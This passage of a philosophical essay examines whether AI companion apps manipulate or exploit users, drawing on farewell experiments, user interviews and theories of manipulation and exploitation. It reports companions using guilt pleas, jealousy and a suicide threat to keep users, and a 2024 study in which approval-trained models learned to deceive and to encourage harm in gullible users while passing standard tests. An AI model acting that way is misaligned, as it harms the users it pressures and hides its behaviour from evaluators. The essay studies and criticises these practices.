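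Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. With the plea, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because neediness put people off. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that some people stayed just long enough to tell Jessie off. Guilt explained none of the effects, which counts against the assumption that pleas work by guilt, but the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika users have romantic relationships with their companions. Guilt could easily matter more to those users.

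Enjoyment didn't explain the effect either, which the researchers take as a sign that the tactics prolong use without benefiting the user. Karpas likewise reports that enjoyment did not increase with engagement. But the questions were about whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun when Jessie's reply appeared, not whether people enjoyed the extra minutes. In a follow-up experiment, the hook and the friendly goodbye both scored about 57 out of 100 on this measure, so people didn't expect to dislike the extra conversation. This rules out the idea that the hook works by promising more fun, but it doesn't show whether people were glad they had stayed.

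The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each tactic. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. Among those who received the plea, 54% were polite and 21% pushed back, one of them with "you're going to stop existing lol". Even after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm, some people softened their exit, and one suggested talking again after eight o'clock. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe this kind of awkwardness, and people felt it with a program they had only just met. But repeating that one is leaving isn't clear evidence of weakness of will, because someone who writes "I really must go, take care" is in the middle of leaving.

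The follow-up experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared the hook with the friendly goodbye after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on built-up rapport. But ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show how people would respond after a year with a companion. The team also didn't repeat the test with the plea, where the length of the relationship seems more likely to matter.

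### What the tactics cost the firm

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an invented app, Companiona, and rated it on scales of up to 100. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The wish to stop using the app averaged 46 after the neutral reply, 74 when the companion restrained the user, 70 when it made the plea, 60 when it pressed for an answer and 43 when it used the hook. The difference between the hook and the neutral reply was not statistically significant. The hook also didn't make people more inclined to complain about the app to others or to think that the firm deserved to be sued, while the plea raised both sharply.

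These ratings qualify De Freitas's remark to Karpas that people are poor at recognising the hook as manipulation. When people read it in someone else's conversation and have to rate how manipulative it is, they rate it as more manipulative than a plain reply, but they don't hold it against the app. Someone in the middle of their own conversation has less reason to consider whether the hook is manipulative. Harvard VPAL adds that the hook appeals less to people's curiosity when they perceive a manipulative intention. The neutral reply in this experiment was rather cold ("Okay. That's all for now"), so the hook might have done worse against a friendlier goodbye.

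These results suggest that well-run engagement optimisation would remove the most obvious pressure and keep the tactics that users don't resent. The hook averaged 3.6 further messages, so it would often pass Chai's test of at least two, while the plea averaged 0.93 and usually wouldn't. A firm that looked at cancellations instead would have even more reason to drop the plea and no evident reason to drop the hook. Yet the plea was more common than the hook in the audit (about 79 replies to 58), so careful testing probably doesn't explain all of the pleas.

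### People who tried to leave

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied people whose attachments had lasted far longer than any the experiments could create. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries for about an hour each. All had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25, and some still were. Thirteen of them then shared extracts from their chats in response to prompts about key moments, such as a conversation at bedtime. The researchers looked for themes in this material without fixing the categories in advance. The participants used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, and general assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

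The worst case involved a young woman on Character.ai whose companion, a character that another user had based on a novel, became possessive and told her what to wear. When she tried to break up with him, he said he would kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the subject of suicide frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. If a human partner said this, most people would call it emotional blackmail. The threat is harmful even though nobody is going to die, because it makes leaving distressing for anyone who takes suicide seriously.

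Other participants described smaller pressures that changed what they did. One woman's companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him "my boy best friend" to avoid a scene, as people do with a jealous partner. The companion reacted a little better to this. Another woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. A student who said he was tired of studying ended up reassuring a companion that asked whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. None of these companions was responding to a goodbye, so an audit of farewells would have missed all three.

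Two participants come closer to the weakness of will Noggle has in mind. One had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Her case is ambiguous, since reconsidering a decision can be sensible. Another wanted to give up Kindroid but could not stick to his decision. He went back because the characters looked so lifelike when they waved and spoke, rather than because of anything they said about needing him. He may well have acted against his better judgement, but more from attraction than from pressure.

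Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews are good evidence of what some companions wrote and how users felt about it, but weaker evidence of design, which users can't observe. The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, so it doesn't show how common any of this is. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so people do leave, even if some find it unpleasant.

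### Friends also ask people to stay

A defender of AI companions can point out that people often ask each other not to leave. Hosts protest that it's early, children beg for another story, and few people would want a lover who never minded saying goodbye. If users want a convincing friend, some reluctance at parting seems to be part of what they want.

For the mildest tactic, this is largely right. "Leaving already?" is often a courtesy, and everyone understands that the guest may go. Participants who read such a reply were no keener to quit the app than those who read the neutral one. This tactic, premature exit, was also the most common in the audit, so the 37.4% includes many replies that might pass as good manners. But about 246 of the 1,000 replies contained only other tactics.

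The comparison with friends helps the defender less when the pressure is stronger, because friends can manipulate each other too. After the main experiment, a participant posted Jessie's reply on Reddit. Other users called the companion clingy and possessive, and one was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. They recognised the behaviour from human relationships and had disliked it there too.

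Friendship also limits pressure in ways that a companion app need not. A friend who wants you to stay gets tired, has work in the morning and uses up some goodwill each time she insists. You can ask the same of her another night. She may also have a reason you would want to consider, such as a bad week she hasn't told you about. Knox and colleagues criticise companions' lack of a natural end, which matters here too because a companion can protest at every goodbye, at any hour. Pressure that would be an occasional lapse in a friend can then become a regular part of the user's evenings.

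None of this requires a companion to be cold. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. They class this as coaxing, which seems harsh. The companion let him go and gave him something pleasant to come back to, as a friend might. They recommend that companions accept an ending "with grace", and this one did quite well by that standard. It is better to judge a companion by what it does after a user says she is leaving than by whether it expresses a wish for company.

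### The four cases as pressure

The hook puts hardly any pressure on the user. It offers her something for staying, and the only unpleasant thing about leaving is the slight rudeness of walking off before a friend has finished. On the pressure account, then, it is not manipulative, even though it was the most effective tactic in the experiment. It can still be manipulative on the Mistake Account, because a user who stays for a secret that doesn't exist yet has been tricked, and one who stays later than she thinks sensible is acting against her better judgement. But if she correctly judges that the secret is worth five minutes, the hook hasn't led her into a mistake.

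The plea is the clearest case of manipulation by pressure. The companion gives the user no good reason to stay and makes it awkward to leave, whether or not she believes it can suffer. The pressure is usually weak, since most people in the experiment left within a minute, but weak pressure can still be manipulation. The plea is also manipulation under the Mistake Account if it is an attempt to make people stay against their better judgement, which is harder to establish if nobody at the firm chose the line. A user who sends one more goodnight and goes to sleep has lost almost nothing, but she has a real complaint if she is still reassuring Luna at midnight.

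The warm companion wishes the user goodnight when she wants to go, so nothing about an ordinary evening is objectionable on the pressure account. Cancelling for good would be harder, because she would lose a companion that remembers her sister's name. But giving up almost anything means losing something pleasant, and the firm isn't threatening her with that loss. If the companion acted hurt or reproachful when she mentioned cancelling, that would be pressure. On the Mistake Account, which also covers trickery, the companion's undeserved agreement is still the more serious worry.

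The comparison companion sends the same messages as the warm companion and is just as easy to leave, so neither is manipulative on the pressure account. The account gives no way to distinguish them, because each firm's reasons for selecting its replies don't affect how easy it is to leave.

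## Influence that nobody intended

An AI companion may plead with a user to stay in words that nobody at the firm wrote. Suppose a model has learned "Please don't go" from the romantic fiction in its training data, an automated test shows that users who get the line stay longer, and the firm's software releases the winning version. The line affects a user just as it would if someone had written it to keep her there. But most definitions of manipulation require an intention, and it is hard to say who intended this.

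### Accounts that require an intention

Susser and colleagues count only intentional influence as manipulation, and Noggle holds that a manipulator must be trying to lead someone astray. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, meaning the manipulator isn't guided by what the other person has reason to do.

A case in Gorin (2014), *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, shows why someone might want such a definition. A man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You had good reason to trust him, and nothing he told you was false. Gorin still thinks the man manipulated you, because he cared only whether his reasons worked on you, and good reasons often work best. By the same logic,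 an AI companion could give excellent advice as part of a scheme to keep someone subscribed.

A test that ranks replies by how long people keep chatting takes no account of whether the advice is sound, but unlike a person with a scheme, it doesn't deliberate. Marcia Baron's view comes closer to covering this case. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that Baron requires only that the manipulator intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. A founder who tells the team to raise retention by whatever works would qualify, even without ever hearing of the particular reply that the test favoured.

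Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes web tools that run an A/B test and automatically install the winning design. Someone who uses one may want only a page that sells, and end up with a page full of dark patterns. She doesn't intend to trick anyone, so trickery accounts don't apply. Klenk thinks she still acts manipulatively, because she is indifferent to how her page influences people.

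### The indifference account

In the 2021 version of this account, Klenk sets two conditions for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. In the later version, the second condition is that the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the manipulator chose the method.

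The condition about aims excludes accidental influence, as when a very tall man intimidates people just by standing near them. The condition about reasons is easier to meet than it may sound, because revealing a reason doesn't require an argument. According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, anything counts if it helps a person recognise the reasons she has and act on that recognition, and a picture or a show of emotion can do this. A friend's worried face may make you see that you should go to a doctor. A companion can therefore be warm without being manipulative.

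We can apply the account by asking what the influencer would have done if the method had revealed no reasons to people. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway because they raise engagement, but not if the designers chose them because they show people a reason to pause.

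A school cafeteria manager puts the salad where pupils will grab it. He cares about their health, and they do have reason to eat salad. Klenk still counts this as manipulation, because the manager chose the placement for its effect and not to help pupils see that reason.

Klenk first called such influence "careless", but Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word misleadingly suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent only to whether their method reveals reasons, so he now calls his account the indifference view.

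He extends it to automated systems by replacing intentions with functions. A rose's thorns have the function of protecting it, though nobody planned them. Posts in Klenk's blog series, including Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), similarly treat YouTube's recommendations as non-accidental because the system optimises for engagement, whatever its designers intended. A companion's reply has a function in this sense if the firm's tests or training favoured such replies for their effect on users. In 2024 Klenk described chatbots tuned for effective influence as a possible future development, but Chai had described building one the year before.

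### The argument from selection

The indifference account gives critics of companions an argument that needs no evidence about anyone's motives:

1. The firm selects its companion's replies because they retain users.
2. Selecting for retention takes no account of whether users have good reason to stay.
3. Influencing people by a method selected in this way is manipulation.
4. Therefore the design is manipulative.

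The practice of selecting replies for retention is well documented at Chai but not at most companion makers. The claim about indifference seems secure, since a firm that releases whatever increases the time users spend chatting will release a teasing style as readily as a valuable one.

A defender can reply that users often stay because the companion is good for them. A restaurant keeps the dishes that sell, and most of them sell because they taste good, so their taste explains the menu even if the owner looks only at sales. Likewise, if a user stays longer because a companion's questions help her think through a problem at work, and the firm keeps that style of questioning because of the extra minutes, then her good reason for staying explains the firm's choice.

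This reply is right that selecting for retention can favour responses that give people reasons, but the owner would also have kept a dish so salty that diners ordered more drinks. Everything on the menu therefore fails Klenk's test, including the excellent soup, because the owner would have kept any dish that sold equally well. That verdict is too harsh, since hardly anyone would say that the soup manipulates the diners.

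It seems better to ask how closely the measure follows people's reasons, and what the firm does when the two diverge. A comedian who keeps the jokes that get laughs can hardly end up with an unfunny act, because being funny is mostly making people laugh. Retention follows value much more loosely, because people also stay out of habit, guilt or suspense. A restaurant owner who learns that salty food is making diners order more drinks, and changes the recipe, isn't indifferent to why they order. Slingshot AI does something similar when it rejects versions of its chatbot that do worse on sycophancy, even if users return to them more often. As another check, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would *want* to spend on a product next month and having the system take the answer into account. A firm that never looks for differences between retention and value can't credibly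 say that value explains its choices.

This amendment narrows the argument to firms that select for retention and would keep a reply even if they knew it worked by pull alone. Critics then need evidence of what a firm checks and what it has rejected, which is harder to get than evidence of its choice of metric.

### Advertisers and entertainers

The argument may still be too broad, because it could also make many ordinary practices count as manipulation. Advertisers choose slogans that sell, and television writers end episodes on cliffhangers so that people will watch the next one.

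Klenk accepts that a great many economic transactions count as manipulative on the account, but denies that this makes them all wrong. Some advertising isn't manipulative on the account. Klenk points out that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits needn't care about the lives of everyone who walks past, because what matters is how the poster influences them. But the marketer must have chosen the list because it informs people. A marketer who would have been willing to use a false list if it sold just as well is being manipulative, even if the poster is the same.

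If this answer makes both film trailers and the plea manipulative, then calling a companion manipulative does little to show whether anyone has a complaint. Klenk holds that manipulation is wrong where the setting calls for persuasion. Parents may steer a toddler without explaining themselves, but they owe more explanation as the child grows up. Talking to a companion sold as a confidant seems to be a setting of this kind, at least when a user asks it whether to leave her job. Someone watching a cliffhanger hasn't asked for advice. On this view, the objection from entertainment is strongest for role-play apps and weakest for companions that people consult about their lives.

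### Training a model on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce manipulation without anyone choosing it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team repeatedly trained the model towards what earned approval. The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

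| Setting | Opening prompts | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that appealed to the user |
| Advice on a risky step | 25,600 | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Booking a ticket | 12,800 | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

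These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded them. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer, so the team reran the therapy setting with only a small share of "gameable" users who approved of harmful encouragement. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It told the groups apart by their descriptions, which hinted that some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

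Training favours a model that adapts to each user, however few users approve of harmful replies, provided the model can recognise those users. Suppose a reply earns one point if the user approves and nothing otherwise, and that 98% of users approve only of sensible replies while 2% approve only of harmful ones. A model that always gives sensible replies averages 0.98 points, one that always gives harmful replies averages 0.02, and one that adapts to each user averages 1. For an app with 12 million monthly users, as Character.ai had, 2% would be 240,000 people.

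The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original, so a firm relying on those tests would have thought it harmless.

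These 2024 results have clear limits. Williams and colleagues simulated the users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They also call their advice setting unrealistic. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but these too are small by 2026 standards. The models were also trained on approval within only one or two turns. When the team tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, so the experiment doesn't show what training on months of retention would produce.

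Some evidence from real people supports this. Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training a model on evaluators' approval can teach it to mislead them about whether its answers are correct. More recently, Shen and colleagues studied everyday advice conversations with agents that had hidden incentives and found measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). That work supports the claim that hidden steering can succeed, but not the claim that training on feedback will produce it.

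### Does the model intend it?

If a model can learn to pick out gullible users, perhaps it has an intention of its own. Carroll and colleagues propose four things to look for in deciding whether an AI system manipulates people:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
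- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

They don't combine these into a final definition. They have the most trouble with intent, which has no agreed measure. But a definition without intent could count a single covert and harmful reply as manipulation, even if a system produced it by chance during trial and error. They want to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern.

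The model in the therapy experiment had the incentive, and its behaviour was systematic, covert and harmful. Its intent is less clear. When the team let it write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for that purpose. This looks like paternalistic scheming, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

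Carroll and colleagues also describe a test of agency that doesn't depend on what a system writes. The test changes how the system's actions affect the world and checks whether it adapts. If teasers stopped keeping people in the app, a finished model might go on writing them, because ordinary chats don't retrain it, but the firm's next round of testing would drop them in favour of whatever worked. By this standard, the whole cycle of testing and retraining, including the firm's staff, is the best candidate for an agent that aims to keep users. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about recommender systems, where repeated retraining may push towards long-term manipulation even if each model optimises only for the short term.

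### Who answers for it?

Saying that a system functions manipulatively doesn't tell us whom to blame. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists possible sources for the missing intention: the designers, the product's purpose, the user, or foreseeable effects, as in negligence. Foreseeable effects are the most promising option for AI companions, because a firm can't avoid responsibility for them by letting software choose the replies.

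Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They start from a modest duty to avoid contributing to harm that a reasonably prudent person would foresee and could prevent. Reports linked Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to suicides, but he had little control over the novel once it was published and couldn't watch people read it. A companion's maker can monitor conversations and change the product at any time. Replika's maker, for instance, reduced its chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play after they had sexually harassed users. Voinea and colleagues conclude that firms can be responsible for harm that nobody there intended, even though firms can't predict a chatbot's individual replies.

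Their argument concerns harm, so it applies less to a hook that makes someone lose ten minutes' sleep. It also doesn't show that the firm is a manipulator, since a firm can be responsible for manipulation without doing it, as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite. Whether the firm itself manipulates users depends more on what its staff knew.

A team that chose retention as its metric and never read the winning replies fits Baron's description of recklessness, because it had an aim and didn't care how the software achieved it. If the team reads the replies, sees that pleas are among the winners and keeps them, it has chosen the pleas, and accounts that require an intention then apply even though the replies haven't changed. Published research shortens the time in which a firm can plead ignorance. Since 2024, anyone training a chatbot on users' approval has had a warning about what it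 can learn, and the makers of the five apps in which De Freitas's team found manipulative farewells have had good reason to check those farewells.

Responsibility for unintended influence can be hard to trace in a large firm. One employee sets the metric, another builds the test and a third approves the release, and perhaps none of them sees a conversation. It would be unfair to call any one of them a manipulator. But it is reasonable to hold the firm responsible, because it divided up the work, receives the income and could appoint someone to read the replies that won the test.

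Sometimes nobody may be to blame. For example, a hobbyist might run a freely available model at home and get a plea that the model picked up from novels. In that case, nobody tested the line or profits from it, and nobody could have noticed it before the hobbyist did.

### The four cases as indifferent influence

On this account, the hook is manipulative because the firm kept it for its effect, whether a scriptwriter or a model wrote it. If what follows is often interesting, the firm could say that users had a reason to stay. But it would need to have checked that they stay because of what follows and not because of the suspense.

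Whether the plea is manipulative depends on its history. If the firm's tests or training favoured it for keeping users, it is manipulative even if nobody at the firm ever read it. If it came from romantic fiction and no selection favoured it, its effect on the user is an accident, and the indifference account doesn't count it as manipulation. Many people would find this hard to accept, because the words are the same in both cases and the user feels the same guilt. The accidental plea becomes manipulative once someone at the firm notices it and keeps it because it helps retention.

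The account is most useful for the warm companion. Tuning its warmth, memory and agreement for subscriptions makes the design manipulative by Klenk's test. By the more lenient standard, whether the design is manipulative depends on what the firm would do if it learned that one of these features retained users without doing them any good. The firm would probably be justified in keeping the companion's memory for a sister's name, but it should remove undeserved agreement.

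The comparison companion does better, but it could still count as manipulation on Klenk's account. Selecting replies by users' later judgements tracks their reasons, though imperfectly, and that would probably be enough for an account like Gorin's. Klenk also asks whether the replies help users see those reasons, and a reply can benefit a user without doing so, as the well-placed salad does. If the companion soothes a user out of a foolish quarrel with her sister and she never understands why it was foolish, she may well rate the conversation highly, but Klenk would still call it manipulation.

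## Exploitation of dependence and trust

A firm could avoid every kind of influence discussed so far and still treat its users badly. Once someone relies on a companion, its maker can raise the price, use what she has confided or sell the app to an owner she doesn't know, all without trying to change her mind. Critics call this exploitation, which means taking unfair or disrespectful advantage of someone.

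Two invented cases show how exploitation and manipulation can occur separately. In the first, a firm charges $300 a month for a companion that costs $3 a month to run. Its website gives both figures and explains that very lonely people will pay that much. A widower reads and understands this, and subscribes because he can't bear his evenings alone. The firm has not misled or pressured him, so if it wrongs him, it does so by exploiting him. In the second, a volunteer gives away a companion that keeps no records. When users stay up late, it tells them that it will lie awake worrying until they go to bed. This manipulates users by tricking them into feeling misplaced guilt. It does not exploit them, because exploiting people involves gaining something from them and the volunteer gains nothing.

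Philosophers disagree about what else exploitation involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation discusses whether the unfairness lies in how people reach a bargain or in what each gets out of it, and whether the exploiter's motives matter. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson thinks a theory of exploitation has to explain both what it means to take advantage of someone and when a transaction is unfair. This is difficult with AI companions, because a user may accept the terms and get a cheap product from a firm that profits from her need.

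### Cheap subscriptions and captive customers

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book drew attention to exploitation outside Marxist theory, thought that both people could gain from an exploitative exchange and consent to it. Some older definitions imply instead that an exploiter can gain only if the other person loses. On Wertheimer's view, a trader who sells water at a ruinous price to someone dying of thirst saves the buyer's life but still exploits him. Wertheimer's fair price is roughly what the thing would cost in a competitive market, where no seller could profit from one buyer's special predicament. In a town with ten water sellers, the same bottle would cost very little, and whatever the trader charges above that price is unfair.

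By this standard, most companions look like a bargain. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents from subscriptions for each hour of use. At that rate, someone who talks for two hours a day pays less than $2 a month. Character.ai spent more on computing than it earned from its users. The widower's firm charges far more than a competitive price, but a rival could easily undercut it.

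Competition protects users less once they are attached to a companion. Suppose a firm charges new users $10 a month, notices that those who have stayed for a year rarely cancel at any price, and starts charging them $40. A rival offers an equally good companion for $10, but a user who switched would lose the companion she is attached to and start again with one that knows nothing about her past year. The firm can charge her the extra $30 only because leaving is hard. On Wertheimer's account, the firm is exploiting her, even if she still thinks her companion is worth $40.

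Real apps do something milder. Muldoon and Parke describe "emotional upselling", in which a firm deepens a user's attachment and then sells extras such as romantic content or an enhanced personality. Some users received a voice message that they had to pay to hear, with a note saying that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one for the first time. Wertheimer's test requires working out what such a message would cost if the recipient weren't attached to the sender, which may be nothing. The test is even harder to apply to the other things users give, such as a year of confidences, because they have no market price.

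### People who can't defend themselves

Robert Goodin argues that exploiting someone breaches a duty to protect the vulnerable. He accepts that people seek an advantage over each other in business or at chess, but considers it unfair when the other person is unable to compete, is no match for them, or is at a disadvantage because of some grave misfortune. It is also unfair when the other person has stopped seeking an advantage in return, as friends and lovers do. Someone who treats her AI companion Luna as a friend won't haggle with it as she would with her phone company, so on Goodin's account Luna's maker acts unfairly if it uses that friendship to sell to her.

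Goodin also gives four conditions under which one person can exploit another's dependence. The relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies, she depends on that particular supplier, and the supplier can give or withhold it at will. A new user of a companion app can easily try another, so she doesn't yet depend on that particular supplier. After two years, all four conditions may well hold, even if the firm has changed nothing. Terms that were fair when she signed up could therefore leave her open to exploitation later.

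An episode involving Replika shows how much control the supplier of an AI companion can have over its users. When its maker, Luka, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit felt they had to post suicide-prevention information, as Muldoon and Parke recount. Luka was dealing with complaints of sexual harassment by its chatbots, so the removal wasn't exploitation in itself. But a firm that can cause so much distress by changing a feature could also charge people to avoid that distress.

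Many users aren't vulnerable in this way, including those in the Elon University survey who didn't expect to miss their chatbot conversations. Goodin's account gives firms a special duty towards users who do depend on a companion, and firms are well placed to identify them because they hold the transcripts.

### Disrespectful use of a need

In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) argues that an exploiter uses a person or her capacities by taking advantage of some vulnerability of hers. Most of us find such conduct shameful, and find it degrading to be treated that way. Wood denies that exploitation is unjust by definition, and thinks a fundamentally just society could still be full of it. On this view, the maker of an AI companion can exploit a lonely user even if she pays a fair price, because her loneliness lets the firm use her capacity for affection.

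This account is broad enough to include dentists, who also make a living from other people's vulnerabilities. Ruth Sample's narrower account, from a 2003 book, counts dealing with someone for gain as exploitation only if it fails to respect their value as a person. That can happen when the exploiter neglects what the other person needs to flourish, profits from an injustice done to them, or trades in a part of their life that should not be for sale.

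Neglect is the easiest of these charges to apply to companions. A firm that can see from its records that a user has dropped her friends, and keeps tuning Luna to retain her, is neglecting something she needs. The objection to trading in intimacy is harder to defend, because people have long paid therapists, dance partners and others for sympathetic company, and not all who paid were exploited.

### Loneliness as a source of demand

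Muldoon and Parke combine several of these objections. They argue that governments have left many people lonely by cutting mental health services, community facilities and welfare, and that companion firms sell a private remedy for this shared problem. Their argument implies that loneliness is partly the result of an injustice. If so, Sample's charge of profiting from injustice also applies.

They then describe a conflict of interest they call the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". A user wants to be less lonely, but the firm earns more if she keeps needing the app, so it can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. They call the result "cruel companionship", after "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises happiness but hinders it.

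Muldoon and Parke think companion apps exploit users in three ways. Constant affirmation makes users rely on the app to manage their feelings. The firm has all the control, because it can change the character's personality or introduce new charges without asking. Easy company may also replace human relationships, and the user may lose the skills those relationships require. In their view, stereotypically feminine traits such as docility and constant availability make the bond with a companion more appealing. They also object to what the products teach people to expect of women, which is a different wrong from exploiting the user.

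The article is theoretical, and its evidence varies in strength. The marketing is easy to document. Replika is marketed as "the AI companion who cares" and Nomi as "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". Muldoon and Parke also reproduce Replika advertisements from 2022 and 2025 as part of their evidence that Luka has targeted lonely men and people who experienced childhood trauma. The evidence that companions replace human contact is weaker. De Freitas, who also led the study of farewells, points out that the two strongest studies suggesting this lacked a comparison group that used no AI.

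Muldoon and Parke write that users become more valuable to the firm as they become more dependent. That is true of subscribers who stay, but not always of heavy users who pay nothing. The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't by itself show that a firm exploits its users, since doctors would also lose business if their patients got better and most still try to cure them.

Arnet (2025), in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, points out that AI companions depend on loneliness for their market. He cites a World Health Organization finding that one in six people experience loneliness and social isolation. Undertakers also profit from a misfortune they didn't cause, and people generally object only if they overcharge the bereaved or frighten them into buying a more expensive coffin. Loneliness makes customers easier to exploit, but a critic still has to show that the firm took unfair advantage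 of it.

### A companion that needs looking after

Attachment theory may explain why attached users are so easy to take advantage of. Psychologists first developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and De Freitas (2026) applies it to AI companions in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. An attached person tries to stay close to the other person, is distressed by separation, turns to them for comfort, and gains confidence from the relationship to do other things. De Freitas argues that users show all four signs with companions.

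The evidence for closeness and distress is fairly good. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. In another, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. Experiments have also found evidence that companions give short-term comfort. The evidence that they give people confidence elsewhere in life is the most tentative of the four, according to De Freitas.

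The more original part of the argument concerns caregiving. People have separate motives for seeking comfort and for giving it to someone who seems distressed. Fans can become attached to a celebrity, but the celebrity doesn't ask a particular fan for help. A companion can comfort a user all evening and then appear to need comfort itself when she says goodnight. If she leaves, she gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need, which De Freitas calls a "double whammy".

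The idea that such messages make users want to look after the companion is still a hypothesis. De Freitas cites the audit of farewells as direct evidence, but the audit shows only that apps write these messages. The farewell experiment found no sign that guilt kept people talking. However, its participants had only just met the companion, and the theory predicts a stronger response from people who are attached to theirs.

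De Freitas suggests that researchers strengthen some participants' attachment to a companion, for instance by having it remember them and confide in them, and test whether its pleas then keep them talking longer. Researchers could also test whether feeling responsible for a companion explains why some heavy users see less of other people, after accounting for the comfort they get from it. De Freitas suspects that adolescents may be especially vulnerable, as may older people who have fewer others to care for after losing relatives or pets.

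If users stay because they are kind, a firm that profits from a companion's pleas is exploiting an admirable trait, which fits Wood's description of using a person's capacities against her. The attachment itself would not be the problem. De Freitas would let companions stay available and sympathetic, but would remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and sudden updates that disrupt the bond.

### What firms owe people who confide in them

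A patient tells her doctor things she tells nobody else and follows advice she can't check. Treatment requires both, and both give the doctor power over her. Medical ethics therefore forbids doctors to use a patient's trust for their own ends. Some ethicists think makers of AI companions have a similar duty, because they invite the same kind of disclosure and reliance.

In *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions*, the bioethicist Michael Baggot (2025) argues that artificial intimacy leads people to reveal what they would otherwise keep private. Companies could then use those details to target advertisements, include product recommendations in romantic conversations or sell the data. A user may trust a recommendation from a companion such as Luna as she would one from a friend. Baggot adds that intimacy can also develop in products sold for other purposes, as when a request for dinner ideas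 turns into a conversation about the user's family. The article mostly describes what firms could do, but these uses are plausible, since Character.ai was already selling advertising when it went bankrupt.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on reliance in *The Code That Binds Us*. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI assistants. They stress that every relationship with an assistant includes a third party, the developer. A person who feels used by a friend can show disappointment or anger, and the friend may care. They assume that an assistant isn't conscious, so it has no feelings for her to appeal to. The developer, meanwhile, can make decisions that affect her at little risk to itself.

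Manzini and colleagues also show that dependence needn't be emotional. A visually impaired man might decide not to enrol in a programme that helps people find their way around a city, because his assistant already does this. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, he is left without help, even if he felt no attachment to it. They conclude that developers shouldn't deliberately create emotional dependence, for instance by having an assistant suggest that it missed the user. They also say developers should test for dependence and take steps to prevent harm when closing a service. They don't apply clinicians' duties directly to developers, but they think the moral reasons behind those duties plausibly apply once people rely on an assistant for something as basic as companionship.

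The comparison with clinicians has obvious gaps. Doctors hold licences, claim expertise and treat people who may be too ill to compare providers. Most companions claim no professional role, and many users want only a fantasy story, for which a psychiatrist's duties would be out of place.

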